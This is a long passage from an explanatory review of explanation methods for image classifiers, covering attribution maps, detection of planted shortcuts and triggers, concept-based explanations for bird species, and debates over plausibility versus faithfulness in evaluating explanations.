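| Heatmaps | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
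| Influential pictures | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Extracted concepts | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Every kind of explanation contained some information about the fault. In 3dshapes, the heatmaps revealed the fault almost every time, even for pictures that lacked the planted signal and came from classes that never had it. Cardozo and colleagues saw nothing in these maps that would have alerted a person.

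This limits the earlier result but doesn't overturn it. The explanations contained traces of the fault, but the second classifier learned to detect them by training on 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or clean, all with the same planted signal. An engineer who has one network and doesn't know what is wrong with it has no such training set. The pictures were also much simpler than X-rays.

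Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, needed fewer networks and no examples of the fault. They compared each suspect network with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting weights. Their anomaly score is the average distance between the suspect's maps and the normal maps, divided by the average distance among the normal maps. This divisor is the baseline that CCM lacks. They counted a network as detected if it scored higher than every normal one on 50 ordinary test pictures.

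Denain and Steinhardt trained four of their networks on photographs, between 10% and 100% of which had the number of the correct class printed in the corner. Integrated Gradients detected all four networks, while Grad-CAM detected only one. No method detected the three networks trained without a certain class, or one trained on photographs with blurred faces. Detection also shows only that a network is unusual, and Grad-CAM did little better than chance at picking out the pictures with the printed number.

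### The sheep that the network called a cow

An attribution map can miss a shortcut because the shortcut is not in the picture. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows and put a red square in the bottom-right corner of the training pictures of sheep. The network learned to associate the square with sheep, and it often mistook sheep for cows in the test pictures, which had no square. For one of these mistakes, the Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep.

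Bacha and George looked for the cause in the training pictures instead. They first measured how strongly each training picture $z_i$ was connected with the test picture $z_j$:

$$S(z_i, z_j) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(z_i),\, \nabla_\theta L(z_j)\big)$$

$L$ is the network's error on a picture, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient of that error with respect to the network's weights. If the gradients for two pictures point the same way, a small training step that reduces the error on one also reduces it on the other. The gradient of $S$ with respect to the pixels of the training picture gives a map of the regions that made the picture influential. The most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

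In a second experiment, the researchers put a patch on between 0% and 100% of the training pictures of dogs and tested the networks on pictures of ships with the same patch. As the share of patched dog pictures rose, the networks labelled more of the ships "dog", and more of the brightest pixels in the training-picture maps fell on the patch. The researchers knew where the patch was, so neither experiment tested whether someone who didn't know about it would have noticed it. The method also requires the training pictures, which a hospital that buys a finished classifier may not have.

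### Searching for an unknown shortcut

Some newer methods generate many candidate shortcuts and test each one. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest to find triggers planted in an image classifier. One secret trigger was a spoon, which could make the network label an image "lawn mower". Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers. One of them, Angus Nicolson's, took a long list of words from a language model and looked for concepts that affected the faulty network more than a clean one. With this method, people don't have to guess the right concept, but they need a clean network for comparison. Triggers that changed the style of the whole picture, such as a wood-grain texture, remained hard to find, much like the blurred background.

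In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues used an AI agent to search for the cues a classifier relies on. The agent proposes a cue, generates or edits pictures with and without it, and records the classifier's scores. If its explanation predicts the scores poorly, it starts again with a new hypothesis. The benchmark had 130 classifiers with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that responds more strongly to birds on a beach.

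The agent's explanations predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of earlier automated methods, but they were less accurate when the preference was unusual. Ten further classifiers each had two planted cues. The agent found both cues in 80% of cases when the classifier needed both, but in only 20% when either was enough, probably because it stopped after finding one. Li and colleagues created the preferences by lowering a detector's score whenever another model failed to find the cue, so the test does not measure how well the agent finds shortcuts that a network has learned from data.

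### Using explanations as an audit

These tests suggest that maps showing nothing unusual are only weak evidence that a classifier is sound. Adebayo and colleagues advise practitioners to start with a suspected signal, choose pictures that contain it, and compute the maps for the label associated with it. A bright region then needs a direct test, because the tags were also bright in the maps of clean networks. An auditor can add the signal to other pictures and count how often the label changes. The team confirmed their planted faults this way, and the test requires no explanations of the classifier.

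An auditor who does not suspect a particular shortcut can check whether the classifier relies on anything outside the object. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removed one patch at a time from a vision transformer's input and recorded how much the probability of the correct label fell. They divided the largest fall outside the object's bounding box by the largest fall inside it, so a ratio above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. High ratios led them to watermarks in ImageNet photographs. But the class "space bar" also had some of the highest ratios, and the keyboard around a space bar is hardly a shortcut like a watermark. A bounding box also does not help find signals inside the object, or signals that people cannot see. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring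 Correlations* (2025) cites evidence that networks can predict a patient's race from medical images in which experts see no sign of it.

More capable AI auditors may miss fewer flaws, but they can still raise many false alarms. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted one flaw in each of 24 models that predict stroke outcomes from patient records, not images, and added eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra, which could only query the models and did not know about the planted flaws, found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. It also reported many other problems, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that the researchers could check failed a test set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to pass, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A comparison script found all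 24 flaws, but Liu and Yang wrote it knowing which three kinds of flaw to look for.

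## A bird classifier explained in ten pictures

An attribution map shows which parts of a picture mattered, but it combines all of the classifier's reasons in one image. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues found that maps for bird photographs almost always highlight the head or upper body, whatever the species (*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, 2022). Their method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), separates the reasons by drawing a map for each neuron, but this produces thousands of maps for one photograph. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues wanted explanations to be few, diverse and human-interpretable, so they reduced the maps to ten using Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE) (*Less Is More*, 2024).

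### One map for each neuron

CRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag by passing a label's score back through the classifier. The difference is that CRP lets relevance through only at chosen neurons:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j}(x \mid \theta \cup \theta_l) = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} \sum_{c \in \theta_l} \delta_{jc}\, R_j(x \mid \theta)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ and $R_j$ are the contributions and relevances from layer-wise relevance propagation, and $z_j$ is the sum of all contributions to unit $j$. The set $\theta_l$ contains the chosen neurons in layer $l$, and $\theta$ contains the choices made in higher layers, including the label. The symbol $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 if $j$ is the chosen neuron $c$ and 0 otherwise, so relevance that reaches any other neuron in that layer stops there.

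For the small network with a tag and a mane, CRP would draw a separate map for each unit. Unit A's map would have 6 points for the tag and 2 for the mane, and unit B's would have 1 point for each. The ordinary map shows only the totals, so readers can't see that A depends mostly on the tag while B uses both cues equally.

A "neuron" here means a whole filter in a convolutional network, together with its feature map. Achtibat and colleagues show what a filter responds to by adding example pictures in which it was most relevant to a label. They found that the pictures with the strongest responses can be misleading, because a filter can respond strongly without affecting the label. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the examples suggested separate filters for a red spot, black eyes and dots. The filter for dots contributed most.

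This detail can help with debugging. In a network trained on ImageNet, several filters helped recognise pictures of safes by detecting a watermark. One of these filters also responded to similar watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers. But the network also used that filter to detect a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so removing it would have harmed legitimate decisions too.

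### From 8,000 maps to ten

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-34, a convolutional network with 34 layers, to recognise 200 bird species. It labelled 81.8% of the test photographs correctly. For a single photograph, CRP would produce about 8,000 maps of this network. DCNE reduces and organises them in four steps:

1. Rank the neurons by their average relevance across the photographs of one species, and keep the maps of the top 300.
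2. Combine the 300 maps of each photograph into ten.
3. Measure how closely each of the ten resembles each of the 300.
4. Use these similarities to group maps from different photographs of the species.

The second step uses non-negative matrix factorisation. Each neuron's map becomes one row of a table $M$, with a column for every pixel. If there are $d$ pixels, the method looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to $M$:

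$$M \approx WH, \qquad M \in \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}^{300 \times d}, \quad W \in \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}^{300 \times 10}, \quad H \in \mathbb{R}_{\geq 0}^{10 \times d}$$

The rows of $H$ are the ten new maps. Each row of $W$ gives the amount of each new map in a sum that approximates one neuron's original map. No entry in either matrix can be negative, so the new maps can't cancel each other out, which tends to make each one cover a distinct part of the picture.

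Suppose a picture has only four regions (crown, beak, wing and tail) and the network has four neurons. Their maps might factorise into two:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 4 & 2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \\ 2 & 1 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

One new map covers the head and the other covers the wing and tail. The fourth neuron's map is the sum of the two. Keeping the two neurons with the largest totals, the fourth (7) and the second (6), would have worked less well because both highlight the head and neither shows the wing and tail separately.

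The ten maps belong to one photograph, and comparing them with those of another photograph pixel by pixel would fail if the birds faced in different directions. DCNE therefore describes each new map by its similarity to the neurons' maps:

$$A_{ij} = \cos\big(\mathcal{E}_s^i(x),\, \mathcal{E}^j(x)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_s^i(x)$ is the $i$-th of the ten maps for photograph $x$, and $\mathcal{E}^j(x)$ is the map of neuron $j$. The cosine is 1 if two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. In the example, the head map's similarities to the four neurons' maps are 1, 1, 0 and 0.58, and the other map's are 0, 0, 1 and 0.82. In a photograph of a bird facing the other way, the head would cover different pixels, but the same neurons should respond to it, so the head map's similarities should be much the same.

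A clustering method called DBSCAN then groups maps with similar lists and discards those that fit no group. Together, the groups summarize the whole species. One group might contain the wing stripes from many photographs. The main text of *Less Is More* gives a maximum of 7 groups per species, but the appendix gives a range of 4 to 10.

### Overlap with the marks in a field guide

To test the maps, Kondapaneni and colleagues chose five species that people often confuse: the Bohemian and cedar waxwings, and the song, white-crowned and white-throated sparrows. They took two to four identifying marks for each species from All About Birds, an online guide by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology. For example, the Bohemian waxwing has a grey belly and the cedar waxwing a yellow one. They paid an annotator $125 to outline every visible mark in 300 photographs, 60 of each species, and checked the outlines.

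They measured how well a map matched a mark by intersection over union, or IoU, which is the area that two regions share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If a mark covers 100 pixels, the bright region of a map covers 150, and they share 50, the two regions together cover 200 pixels and the IoU is 0.25. An explanation's score for a mark $f$ is the average, over the $N$ photographs of a species, of the IoU of its best map:

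$$Q_f = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \max_{a \in \mathcal{E}(x)} \mathrm{IoU}\big(a > t,\; V_f(x)\big)$$

$V_f(x)$ is the outlined mark, $\mathcal{E}(x)$ is the set of maps for the photograph, and $t$ is the brightness above which a pixel counts as highlighted. The researchers chose $t$ separately for each method and species, using photographs they had set aside.

The 300 CRP maps had the highest average score, and DCNE's ten maps came second. DCNE scored higher than Grad-CAM and several related methods, even though the researchers gave these methods one map for every convolutional layer. It also scored much higher than the maps of the ten most relevant neurons, which often highlighted the same part of the bird. The last comparison is the fairest because both explanations contain ten maps, and it shows that the factorisation improves on ranking the neurons alone.

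All the averages were low, at about 0.3 or less. For two regions of equal size, an IoU of 0.3 means that less than half of each lies inside the other. The score for each mark comes from the map that best matches its outline, so someone looking at ten maps without the outlines would not know which one to match with the yellow belly. As Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, using the best map also favours methods that produce more maps. This makes DCNE's second place more impressive, since it had only ten chances to match each mark while CRP had 300.

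### What "1/30 of the explanations" means

The claim that DCNE produces 1/30 as many explanations as CRP is based on comparing DCNE's ten maps with the 300 CRP maps that remain after ranking. Ten maps are 1/800 of the original 8,000. Ranking cuts the number of maps to about 1/27, almost as large a reduction as the factorisation, which cuts the remaining 300 to 1/30.

The claim that this lowers quality only a little is also relative to the 300 maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not score the full set, so how much quality is lost by dropping the other 7,700 is unknown. The loss may not be negligible, because when they made the ten maps from different numbers of neurons, between 10 and 300, the scores rose with the number of neurons for every species. Neurons far down the ranking still contributed something useful, and the experiment did not test more than 300.

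For most species, the match with the expert marks improved up to about 25 maps and got worse beyond that. The researchers chose ten instead because it is closer to the number of things they think people can take in.

### When the marks and the maps disagree

A low IoU does not always mean a map is wrong. The guide treats the white stripes on a Bohemian waxwing's wing as one mark, but DCNE put each stripe in its own map. With two stripes of equal size, a map that covers one perfectly scores only 0.5. For the white-crowned sparrow, one group of maps combined the orange beak with the black-striped crown. If the beak covers 50 pixels and the crown 100, a perfect map of both scores only 0.33 for the beak.

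The network may also not use a mark at all. Every method scored poorly on the white area under the cedar waxwing's tail, and Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network does not detect it. Yet the network labelled all the cedar waxwings in the test set correctly. An explanation that highlighted the white area would have agreed with the guide but might have been false. The researchers acknowledge that networks need not use the features that people use. The overlap therefore measures plausibility, and there are other objections to using it as a standard.

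For each species, only one or two groups of maps matched an outlined mark well. Some of the others showed features that the guide mentions but the annotator had not outlined, such as the white bars on a white-throated sparrow's reddish-brown wings. One group for the cedar waxwing matched the guide's remark that these birds perch at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit. Kondapaneni and colleagues count this as a sensible feature, but a network that relies on branches might fail on a waxwing in the snow. It has the same kind of problem as the classifier that recognised boats by the water beneath them. Other groups were hard to interpret, and some of the ten maps mainly highlighted the background.

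Factorising the maps can also bring back the problem CRP was meant to solve. If one neuron responds to the colour of a crown and another to its stripes, their maps highlight the same pixels, and the factorisation merges them. The viewer again sees that the crown mattered but not why. Such a merger could also hide opposite effects on the classification. Achtibat and colleagues, for example, found four filters that all responded to buttons, often to the same part of a picture. The filters for round buttons counted in favour of the label "remote control", while a filter for keyboard layouts counted against it.

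### Whether people can understand the ten maps

The argument for using few maps comes from psychology. Kondapaneni and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven" for the idea that people have a limited "perception budget", which restricts how many maps there can be. They also cite a 2002 study by Pollock, Chandler and Sweller for the finding that people process complex information better one element at a time, which favours several simple maps over one complicated map. Together, the two papers make it plausible that ten maps are easier to use than 300, but they do not show that ten are easy enough. Miller's limit came from tasks such as judging tones and recalling digits, and a heatmap of a bird's wing may take more effort to interpret than a digit.

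The researchers did not ask people to use DCNE's explanations, so the claim that the explanations are understandable is a reasonable hypothesis that the experiment did not test. The annotator outlined marks in photographs without seeing any maps, and the researchers themselves judged which groups made sense. They left user tests for later work, including a test of whether the maps help people learn to tell similar species apart.

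The closest evidence from users comes from Achtibat and colleagues, who trained one network to rely on a thick black border around the picture and another that did not. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and gave each of five groups of 25 a different kind of explanation. The participants knew about the border and had to say whether it had influenced the answer. The results for three of the groups were:

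| | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example pictures | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50%. The participants did best with CRP but rated it the least clear of the five methods, perhaps because it gave them more to look at. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than chance, yet they were the most confident. So how clear people find an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helps them. The study did not vary the number of CRP maps, so we can't tell from it how many are too many. The participants also knew to look for a border, which is easier than looking for an unknown fault.

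The test with bird marks also did not measure faithfulness. The researchers could have covered the regions that the ten maps highlighted and recorded how far the score fell. Three of them later included a related check in a method for comparing two networks. In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) factorise each network's activations into concepts, then replace the strengths of one concept with values predicted from the other network and see whether the labels change.

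In the doctoral thesis *Aligning and Comparing Vision Representations to Improve Understanding and Performance*, Kondapaneni (2025) is more sceptical about simple explanations. Kondapaneni argues that explanation methods often simplify too much, partly because users prefer simple explanations, and that there is no reason to expect these to be enough for a complex model. Kondapaneni also notes that people cannot read thousands of explanations, so something has to select the interesting ones. One experiment compared two networks that recognised the handwritten digits 3, 5 and 8 with 94% and 98% accuracy. A standard clustering method summarised each network as a few groups of typical pictures. The two summaries looked the same, although the less accurate network confused some 3s with 5s.

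## Scoring explanations by their agreement with people

Kondapaneni and colleagues compared their bird maps with the marks in a field guide, and many researchers judge explanations by similar comparisons with people. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) argues that researchers should stop using plausibility, or agreement with people, as a criterion. It cites a review of 312 papers that introduced new explanation methods between 2014 and 2020. Of the 181 papers that evaluated their explanations with numbers, 62 measured plausibility, making it the most common criterion.

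The main argument for plausibility is that people accept and interpret an explanation more easily when it matches what they expect. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, includes plausibility among its goals for this reason. Agreement with people is also easy to measure, since a computer can compare thousands of attribution maps with regions that people have marked.

### Two uses of agreement

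An attribution map depends on both the classifier and the method that draws the map. Researchers can use the maps' agreement with people to compare classifiers using the same method, or to compare methods on the same classifier.

The toy horse classifier, which gives 3 points for a tag and 1 for a mane, shows why the difference matters. Suppose that people mark the mane, and that agreement is the share of the credit that falls on it. A second classifier uses only the mane. One explanation method divides the credit faithfully, and another highlights the mane whatever the classifier does.

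| | Agreement for the classifier that relies on the tag | Agreement for the classifier that uses only the mane |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful method | 25% | 100% |
| Method that always highlights the mane | 100% | 100% |

Low agreement shows which classifier relies on the tag when the explanation method is faithful, but the two classifiers score equally well with the other method. A researcher who tested both methods on the classifier that relies on the tag and chose the one with higher agreement would therefore choose the method that hides this reliance.

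### Explanation alignment

Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Explanation Alignment*, use agreement to compare classifiers. They take an attribution map for each picture and compare it with the region that matters to people, such as the mouth in a photograph of someone smiling. Explanation alignment is the average agreement over $N$ pictures:

$$EA = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i$$

The agreement $A_i$ for a picture can be the intersection over union (IoU) of the marked region and the bright part of the map, or the result of the Pointing Game, which is 1 if the brightest point of the map lies inside the marked region and 0 otherwise. If people had marked a whole horse, a classifier that recognises it by its head alone would have a low IoU but do well in the Pointing Game. A single stray bright pixel can change the Pointing Game result from 1 to 0 but hardly affects the IoU.

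In their first experiment, Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of each picture in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures in which the colour revealed the digit, and another on pictures with random colours.

| | Trained with random colours | Trained with colours that reveal the digit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours reveal the digit | 98.1% | 99.6% |
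| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Brightest point on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Brightest point on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |

If the test pictures had the same colours as the training pictures, an engineer judging by accuracy would have preferred the network that relied on the square. The engineer could have noticed the problem from the low agreement between that network's explanations and the digit.

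The overlap with the square is stronger evidence than the overlap with the digit. According to an online catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, a German AI research centre, comparing a map with a region tests faithfulness if the design of the data makes the classifier use that region, and plausibility if people merely judged the region to be relevant. Bang and colleagues had planted the square, and the fall in accuracy confirmed that the network relied on it.

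The second experiment used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to train networks to recognise smiles. In the training pictures for one network, black hair went with smiling at a ratio of 100 to 1. This network correctly classified 93.6% of test pictures with a similar bias, but only 66.2% of balanced ones. The brightest point of its Grad-CAM maps was never on the mouth, whereas for a network trained on balanced pictures it was there 26.3% of the time.

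Bang and colleagues argue that their method can reveal such a bias without anyone suspecting it in advance. A low score can give a warning, but another of their experiments shows that it doesn't establish what is wrong, if anything. They trained three networks on the balanced pictures, and all three were 92% to 93% accurate. The brightest point was in the mouth in 84% of pictures for one network, but in only 0.2% for another, which mostly highlighted the nose. Judged by the mouth alone, this second network looks as bad as the one that relied on hair, but Bang and colleagues acknowledge that people can also recognise a smile from the rest of the face. Low agreement is a reason to investigate a classifier, but it depends on which region someone decided to mark.

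### Results for 195 networks

Bang and colleagues then computed explanation alignment for 195 ImageNet classifiers, using the boxes people had drawn around the objects. They used plain gradients for all networks and Grad-CAM for the 150 with convolutional layers. The average overlap ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so the choice of explanation method can affect the result as much as the choice of network.

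Vision transformers scored lower than convolutional networks, but their gradient maps tend to highlight rectangular patches, which changes the overlap regardless of what evidence the network uses. Bang and colleagues therefore advise against comparing scores across the two designs. Whether they used overlap or the Pointing Game mattered less, because the networks ranked in much the same order on both measures (correlation 0.90).

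Some accurate networks had low alignment, and the reverse also occurred. Alignment also did not predict how well a simple classifier could use a network's features to classify pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, after training on one example per class. The CIFAR-100 result is limited evidence against the measure, because most of the pictures contain a single object, with little background to mislead a network.

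A classifier can have high alignment and still rely on a shortcut. Bang and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises apples only by their redness, so all of its evidence lies on the apple. An average score can also hide a shortcut that affects few pictures. The blue strips that influenced the aeroplane classifier appeared in only one small group of maps, so a good average would have given no reason to look for them.

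### PASTA and predicted ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinions of explanations instead of comparing maps with marked regions. Their system, PASTA, covers 20 explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, LIME and concept bottlenecks. Using opinions lets them compare an attribution map with a list of concepts, which has no highlighted region to check against a marked one.

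The team explained the decisions of seven networks on 1,000 images from four collections. A psychologist helped design the rating procedure, and the team trained the 24 participants beforehand. Five people answered each question about each explanation on a five-point scale. This produced about 633,000 ratings, or about 26,000 per participant, so the data cover many explanations but reflect the opinions of few people. On most questions, the participants preferred attribution maps to concept bottlenecks.

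Because new ratings are expensive, Kazmierczak and colleagues trained a network to predict them. It works in four steps:

1. Draw the attribution map over the picture, or write the concepts as a sentence.
2. Turn the result into a vector with a vision-language model, a network that has learned from pictures and text together.
3. Add the label that the explanation is about.
4. Use a small network to predict the most common of the five ratings.

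They tested the predictions on images and explanation methods left out of the training data. The table shows how well one of the two best versions and a single human rater each correlate with the most common rating. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions put the explanations in exactly the right order.

| Question | PASTA | One rater |
|---|---|---|
| Does it match how I would explain the label? | 0.50 | 0.84 |
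| Can it be trusted? | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Is it easy to understand? | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Could people of any background understand it? | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| How much did it change after a slight change to the picture? | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| How much did it change after a strong change to the picture? | 0.20 | 0.79 |

The comparison probably overstates how well the human rater does, because the rater's own answer helps determine the most common one. Even so, PASTA only partly reproduces people's opinions. It predicts whether an explanation matches people's own much better than whether they find it easy to understand. Kazmierczak and colleagues used the version trained on the first question in all their applications, so these applications favour plausible explanations.

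PASTA's predictor receives the explanation and the label but has no access to the classifier. It would therefore give a faithful map and an invented one the same rating if they looked the same. Kazmierczak and colleagues recommend using it with a measure of faithfulness.

To test using predicted ratings to decide which explanation people see, they chose the method whose explanation had the highest predicted rating for each image. The chosen explanations had an average faithfulness of 0.063, compared with 0.058 for all methods, so choosing appealing maps did not reduce faithfulness on average. However, these averages cover all images, so it is unclear whether the same was true when the classifier was wrong.

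In another experiment, they modified RISE, a method that hides random parts of a picture and gives each random mask a weight based on the classifier's score. They replaced this weight with a mixture:

$$w = \lambda S_{\text{PASTA}} + (1 - \lambda) S_{\text{proba}}$$

Here $S_{\text{PASTA}}$ is the predicted rating, $S_{\text{proba}}$ is the classifier's score, and $\lambda$ determines how much the rating counts. When $\lambda$ is 1, the classifier's score no longer affects the map. For a picture labelled "home or hotel", raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 increased the predicted rating from 4.13 to 4.32 and cut faithfulness from 0.098 to 0.033. For a second picture, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and faithfulness barely changed. These are only two examples, but in both the predicted rating was highest when the classifier's score had no effect on the map.

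PASTA is also hard to use for comparing classifiers. When Kazmierczak and colleagues used larger vision transformers, the ratings fell for maps based on the networks' activations but not for maps made by altering the picture. They suspect that the larger networks produce stray bright spots in the activations. If so, the lower ratings come from a flaw in the maps and do not show that the larger networks rely on worse evidence.

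### Maps from networks with random weights

Adebayo and colleagues (2018) ran a weight-randomisation test, replacing learned weights with random ones, and some methods still produced convincing maps. Gradient-times-input maps, for example, still showed the outline of a bird, partly because the calculation includes the pixel values. Such a map could still have agreed with people's markings of the bird. PASTA could not have detected the problem either, because its input image would have been nearly the same before and after the randomisation.

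This matters for explanation alignment, which is only informative if the map depends on what the network has learned. Bang and colleagues used plain gradients and Grad-CAM, which both passed the test. But passing does not prove that a method is faithful, because a method that drew a different random pattern for every set of weights would also pass.

Later researchers kept the idea behind the test but questioned how it measured the change in the maps. The result depends on the measure of similarity between maps, and noisy maps can look different without being more faithful. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two fixes. One averages the maps over slightly altered copies of the picture to reduce the noise. The other measures whether the maps become more complex once all the weights are random, instead of comparing the maps directly.

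### The case against rewarding plausibility

Jin and colleagues note that classifiers make mistakes and rely on shortcuts, which explanations are supposed to reveal. They compare an explanation to a peer reviewer or an opposition party. By this analogy, choosing explanation methods for their plausibility is like rewarding reviewers for approving papers.

*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) similarly argues that comparing explanations with what people know about a task provides no useful information about how the classifier works, because that knowledge is independent of the classifier. This is right when methods are compared on a classifier whose evidence is unknown, but not in general. If other tests had already shown that a classifier used the mane, a map that highlighted the mane would be evidence that the method was faithful. When a method is faithful,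 disagreement between its explanations and people's can reveal a shortcut, as it did with the coloured square.

Jin and colleagues object to selecting or adjusting explanation methods for plausibility, but they accept training a classifier to use evidence that people find plausible. They also cite the 2022 tests with planted faults as a proper use of plausibility, in which it is a step towards finding a bias. Their criticism therefore applies more to how PASTA selects explanations than to explanation alignment.

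They also argue that plausibility does not measure transparency, meaning how well people can see how the classifier turns its input into an answer. Comparing an explanation with a human one does not check whether it matches how the classifier works.

An explanation can be understandable without being plausible. Jin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that tells bees from flies. If a map highlights an unexpected region, people may be unable to tell what the classifier used. Highlighting the features people would use fixes this, but so does keeping the unexpected region and adding a few words to describe what is in it. The copyright tag, a real example, is implausible as evidence for a horse, but once someone recognises it on the map, the classifier's mistake is easy to understand.

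### Misleading explanations

Jin and colleagues call an explanation misleading when it is plausible but the answer it explains is wrong. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) call the same danger the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation can make people trust advice they should reject.

Suppose a classifier is right 90% of the time, and a more plausible explanation method makes doctors accept its answers in an additional 5% of cases. Jin and colleagues calculate that a tenth of these extra answers will be wrong, so doctors will accept wrong answers in another 0.5% of cases. The calculation assumes that plausibility is unrelated to whether the answer is right. But even a method chosen for its plausibility might draw less convincing maps when the classifier is wrong, and only testing can show whether it does.

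Jin and colleagues looked for evidence in an earlier study of 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded the brain tumours in 25 MRI scans as high or low. The doctors first gave their own judgement, then saw the AI's answer with a heatmap and made a final decision. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely the heatmap matched their clinical judgement. Jin and colleagues report that the doctors trusted the AI's answers more when the heatmaps were more plausible.

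Jin and colleagues measured trust by whether a doctor's final decision agreed with the AI. They admit that this measure is weak, because a doctor may have reached the same answer independently. Such a doctor may also have rated the heatmap more favourably because the answer seemed right. The data fit the claim that plausible heatmaps increase trust, but they do not establish which caused which. Jin and colleagues also analysed data from a study that compared explanation methods, and found that choosing methods by plausibility can make misleading explanations more likely.

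### When a person and a classifier do better together

Jin and colleagues also proved two theorems about people who use a classifier's advice. Let $h$ be the person's accuracy alone, $m$ the classifier's accuracy alone, and $t$ their accuracy as a team. Let $a_r$ be the share of the classifier's right answers that the person accepts, and $a_w$ the share of its wrong answers. If the person falls back on their own judgement after rejecting an answer, and that judgement is equally accurate whether the classifier is right or wrong, then

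$$t = h + m(1-h)\,a_r - h(1-m)\,a_w.$$

The second term is the gain from accepting right answers in cases the person would have got wrong. The third is the loss from accepting wrong answers in cases the person would have got right.

The first theorem covers explanations whose plausibility is unrelated to correctness. If plausibility alone determines what the person accepts, then $a_r$ and $a_w$ equal a common share $a$, and the team's accuracy is $t = h + a(m-h)$, which always lies between the person's accuracy and the classifier's. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time and a classifier 90%. If the doctor accepts 60% of the classifier's answers, the team is right 86% of the time. More plausible maps might raise acceptance to 80% and the team's accuracy to 88%, but the team could not exceed the classifier's 90% even if the doctor accepted every answer.

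The second theorem gives the conditions under which the team does better than both. In this example, the team beats the classifier if $a_r > 0.44\,a_w + 0.56$. If a doctor accepted 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, this condition would hold and the team would be right 93.1% of the time. The explanations have to be more convincing when the classifier is right than when it is wrong, so making all of them more convincing is not enough.

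The first theorem shows that uninformative maps do not help by themselves, but it does not show that a team of doctor and classifier must fail. Doctors also consider how confident they are in their own judgement. If they rejected the classifier's answer mainly when they had good reason to be confident, the team could do better than either the doctor or the classifier alone, even with uninformative maps.

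In experiments with text tasks, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) found that explanations increased blind trust and did not help people judge when to rely on the AI. Explanations written by human experts helped no more than the AI's, although people should have found them plausible. The paper suggests that an AI could instead act as a devil's advocate and explain its doubts, even when it agrees with the person.

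## An experiment in which people predicted the classifier

People can like an explanation without learning anything about the classifier. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) argue that someone understands a classifier if they can predict its output on new images. They tested whether six attribution methods helped 1,150 participants make such predictions. Some methods helped with a biased classifier and a classifier of leaves, but none helped with a classifier that confused two kinds of fox.

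### Complete and understandable explanations

Colin and colleagues expect the most useful explanations to lie somewhere between complete and simple ones. A complete explanation, such as the full list of a network's weights, can be impossible to understand, and a simple one, such as "it looks at the animal's face", may be false.

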